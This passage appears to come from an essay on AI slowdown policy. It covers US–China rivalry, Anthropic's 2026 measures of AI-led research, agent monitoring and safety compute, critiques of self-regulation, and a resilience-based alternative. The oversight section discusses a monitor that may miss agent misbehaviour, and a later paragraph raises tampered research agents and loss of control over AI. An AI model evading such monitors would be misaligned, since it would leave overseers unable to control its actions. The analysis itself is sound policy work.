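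Rivalry is the most obvious obstacle to a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's first essay. But President Trump refused a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI. Amodei opposes a full stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also supports export controls on chips, which protect the American lead but probably make China less willing to cooperate.

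Amodei wants an extra year or two, but Kapoor and Narayanan say that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, and that rival states can catch up equally fast. If they are right, American companies would lose their lead if they alone slowed down to gain a year. To avoid that, either China would have to slow down too or the gap would have to widen. A slowdown of a few months might still be worthwhile, for instance to give defenders time to fix the security flaws that a new model can find.

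In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, agrees that companies must never hand control of AI development to AI, and he supports laws against it. But he thinks fear of self-improvement is producing policies that treat any use of AI in AI research as a disease, and that these could sacrifice economic growth, medical progress and national security. The distinction between using AI in research and handing it control is useful, but it may be hard to enforce, because people could go on approving every decision after they had stopped understanding the reasons for it.

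Others think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A ban avoids having to choose the right speed, but somebody would still have to decide which models are too powerful before anyone had built them.

### Three measures from inside Anthropic

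Nobody can tell whether a company is slowing down without some way to measure its pace. In September 2026 Anthropic proposed three measures and reported its own figures, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the main results:

| Measure | Anthropic's figure |
|---|---|
| Share of AI research and development that AI leads | 26% in August, under 1% in February |
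| Oversight of AI agents | Monitor blocked about 1 in 47,000 decisions in August |
| Share of research compute spent on safety | About 6%, in one week of July |

According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, "leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. This is level 4 on the Epoch AI scale used for the ratings, which runs from 0 to 5. Anthropic says Claude has not reached level 5, full autonomy, in any part of the work it measured.

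The oversight figure shows why Kolt and colleagues expect to need automated checks. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and the monitor blocked about 21,000 of them. A separate system reviewed the records afterwards and sent people about 50 high-priority cases a week. The low block rate is hard to interpret, because the agents may rarely misbehave or the monitor may miss most of what they do wrong.

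The safety figure is also less informative than it looks. A company can raise the share by relabelling research it would have done anyway. If total compute is growing quickly, the amount of safety research can also grow quickly while its share stays the same. Anthropic calls 6% a conservative estimate and points out that some safety research needs people more than chips. It also acknowledges that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

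Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. This conflict of interest shows that people outside the companies should choose the measures and collect the data, though it doesn't show that Amodei is wrong about the danger. Amodei accepts in his second essay that self-regulation is not enough.

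Outside checks have problems too. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubts that a law requiring risk reports could stop a determined company from gaming them. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law but uses another in practice. He also thinks companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect. Anthropic's heavy cuts to METR's report partly support this.

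### Preparing for shocks of any kind

Narayanan and Kapoor draw almost the opposite lesson from uncertainty. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish how new methods are invented from how products are developed, adopted and spread through society. Laboratories may invent quickly, but firms have to reorganise, workers have to learn and regulators have to be satisfied before much changes.

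One example is a tool that hospitals used to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave away the answer in the tests but didn't help predict new cases. After such failures, hospitals adopt new tools slowly. More broadly, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

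Narayanan and Kapoor reject forecasts of a sudden jump to superintelligence and think policy should not rest on them, but they don't claim to know how AI will affect society. In their current newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they warn against "the false comfort of prediction" and say that policymakers will have to react nimbly to effects that nobody can foresee. They call this approach resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, wherever the harm comes from.

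In cybersecurity, for example, programs that find software flaws have outperformed people for years. Governments left these programs freely available, and defenders used them to find and fix flaws before attackers found them. Against biological attacks, companies that make DNA can screen their orders, whether or not the customer had help from AI. After the Flash Crash, regulators brought in circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast, whatever the cause.

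Restricting access to AI models is more brittle, according to Kapoor and Narayanan. Many people know how to build AI systems, whereas nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. If a government relied on restrictions and somebody found a much cheaper way to train models, its defence would fail all at once. They add that emergency restrictions burden companies that have done no harm, and often bypass the normal democratic process.

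Critics can point out that the leading AI companies' revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with slow uptake. More important, the feedback loop in AI research doesn't depend on adoption by hospitals and banks, because the laboratories that invent the technology are also among its quickest users. Anthropic already uses AI in some way for more than 90% of its research.

In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a July 2026 interview in Persuasion, Narayanan says that companies employ a growing number of software engineers even though AI now writes most code. Engineers also decide what to build and take responsibility for the result, and those parts of the job have expanded. This fits METR's finding that AI mostly speeds up research as an assistant. But the share of work that Claude leads has risen from under 1% to 26%, which suggests that this arrangement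 may not last long.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that they will go on resembling those of electricity. It still suggests that the policy conclusions drawn from that reasoning may be right, because a country facing an abnormal technology needs strong defences even more.

Kapoor and Narayanan grant that slow adoption gives little protection against misuse, since an attacker doesn't need to reorganise a company before doing harm. They don't expect a smooth transition, and they think schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. Resilience therefore needs to be built quickly, but by Narayanan's own account policymakers took well over a decade to recognise the effects of social media. A strategy that takes ten years to work depends on a forecast that there will be that much time. Resilience also does little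 against irreversible harm, such as a permanent loss of control over AI systems.

Much of the preparation for AI would be worth doing however fast AI develops. The research organisation RAND (2026) argues that AI policy should aim above all for resilience, instead of waiting to see what happens, as it does now. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, also from RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) look for policies that perform well across many possible courses of AI. They point out that AI research agents already have access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models, so somebody who tampered with an agent could subtly influence the systems it helps to build. Securing those agents makes sense whether AI research is speeding up twofold or not at all.

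Kapoor and Narayanan list other measures that both they and their opponents support, including transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. In 2026 they had not yet seen concrete federal action on these measures in the United States. They suspect this is partly because resilience requires Congress, many agencies and local institutions to work together for years, while a president can restrict an AI company with a single order.
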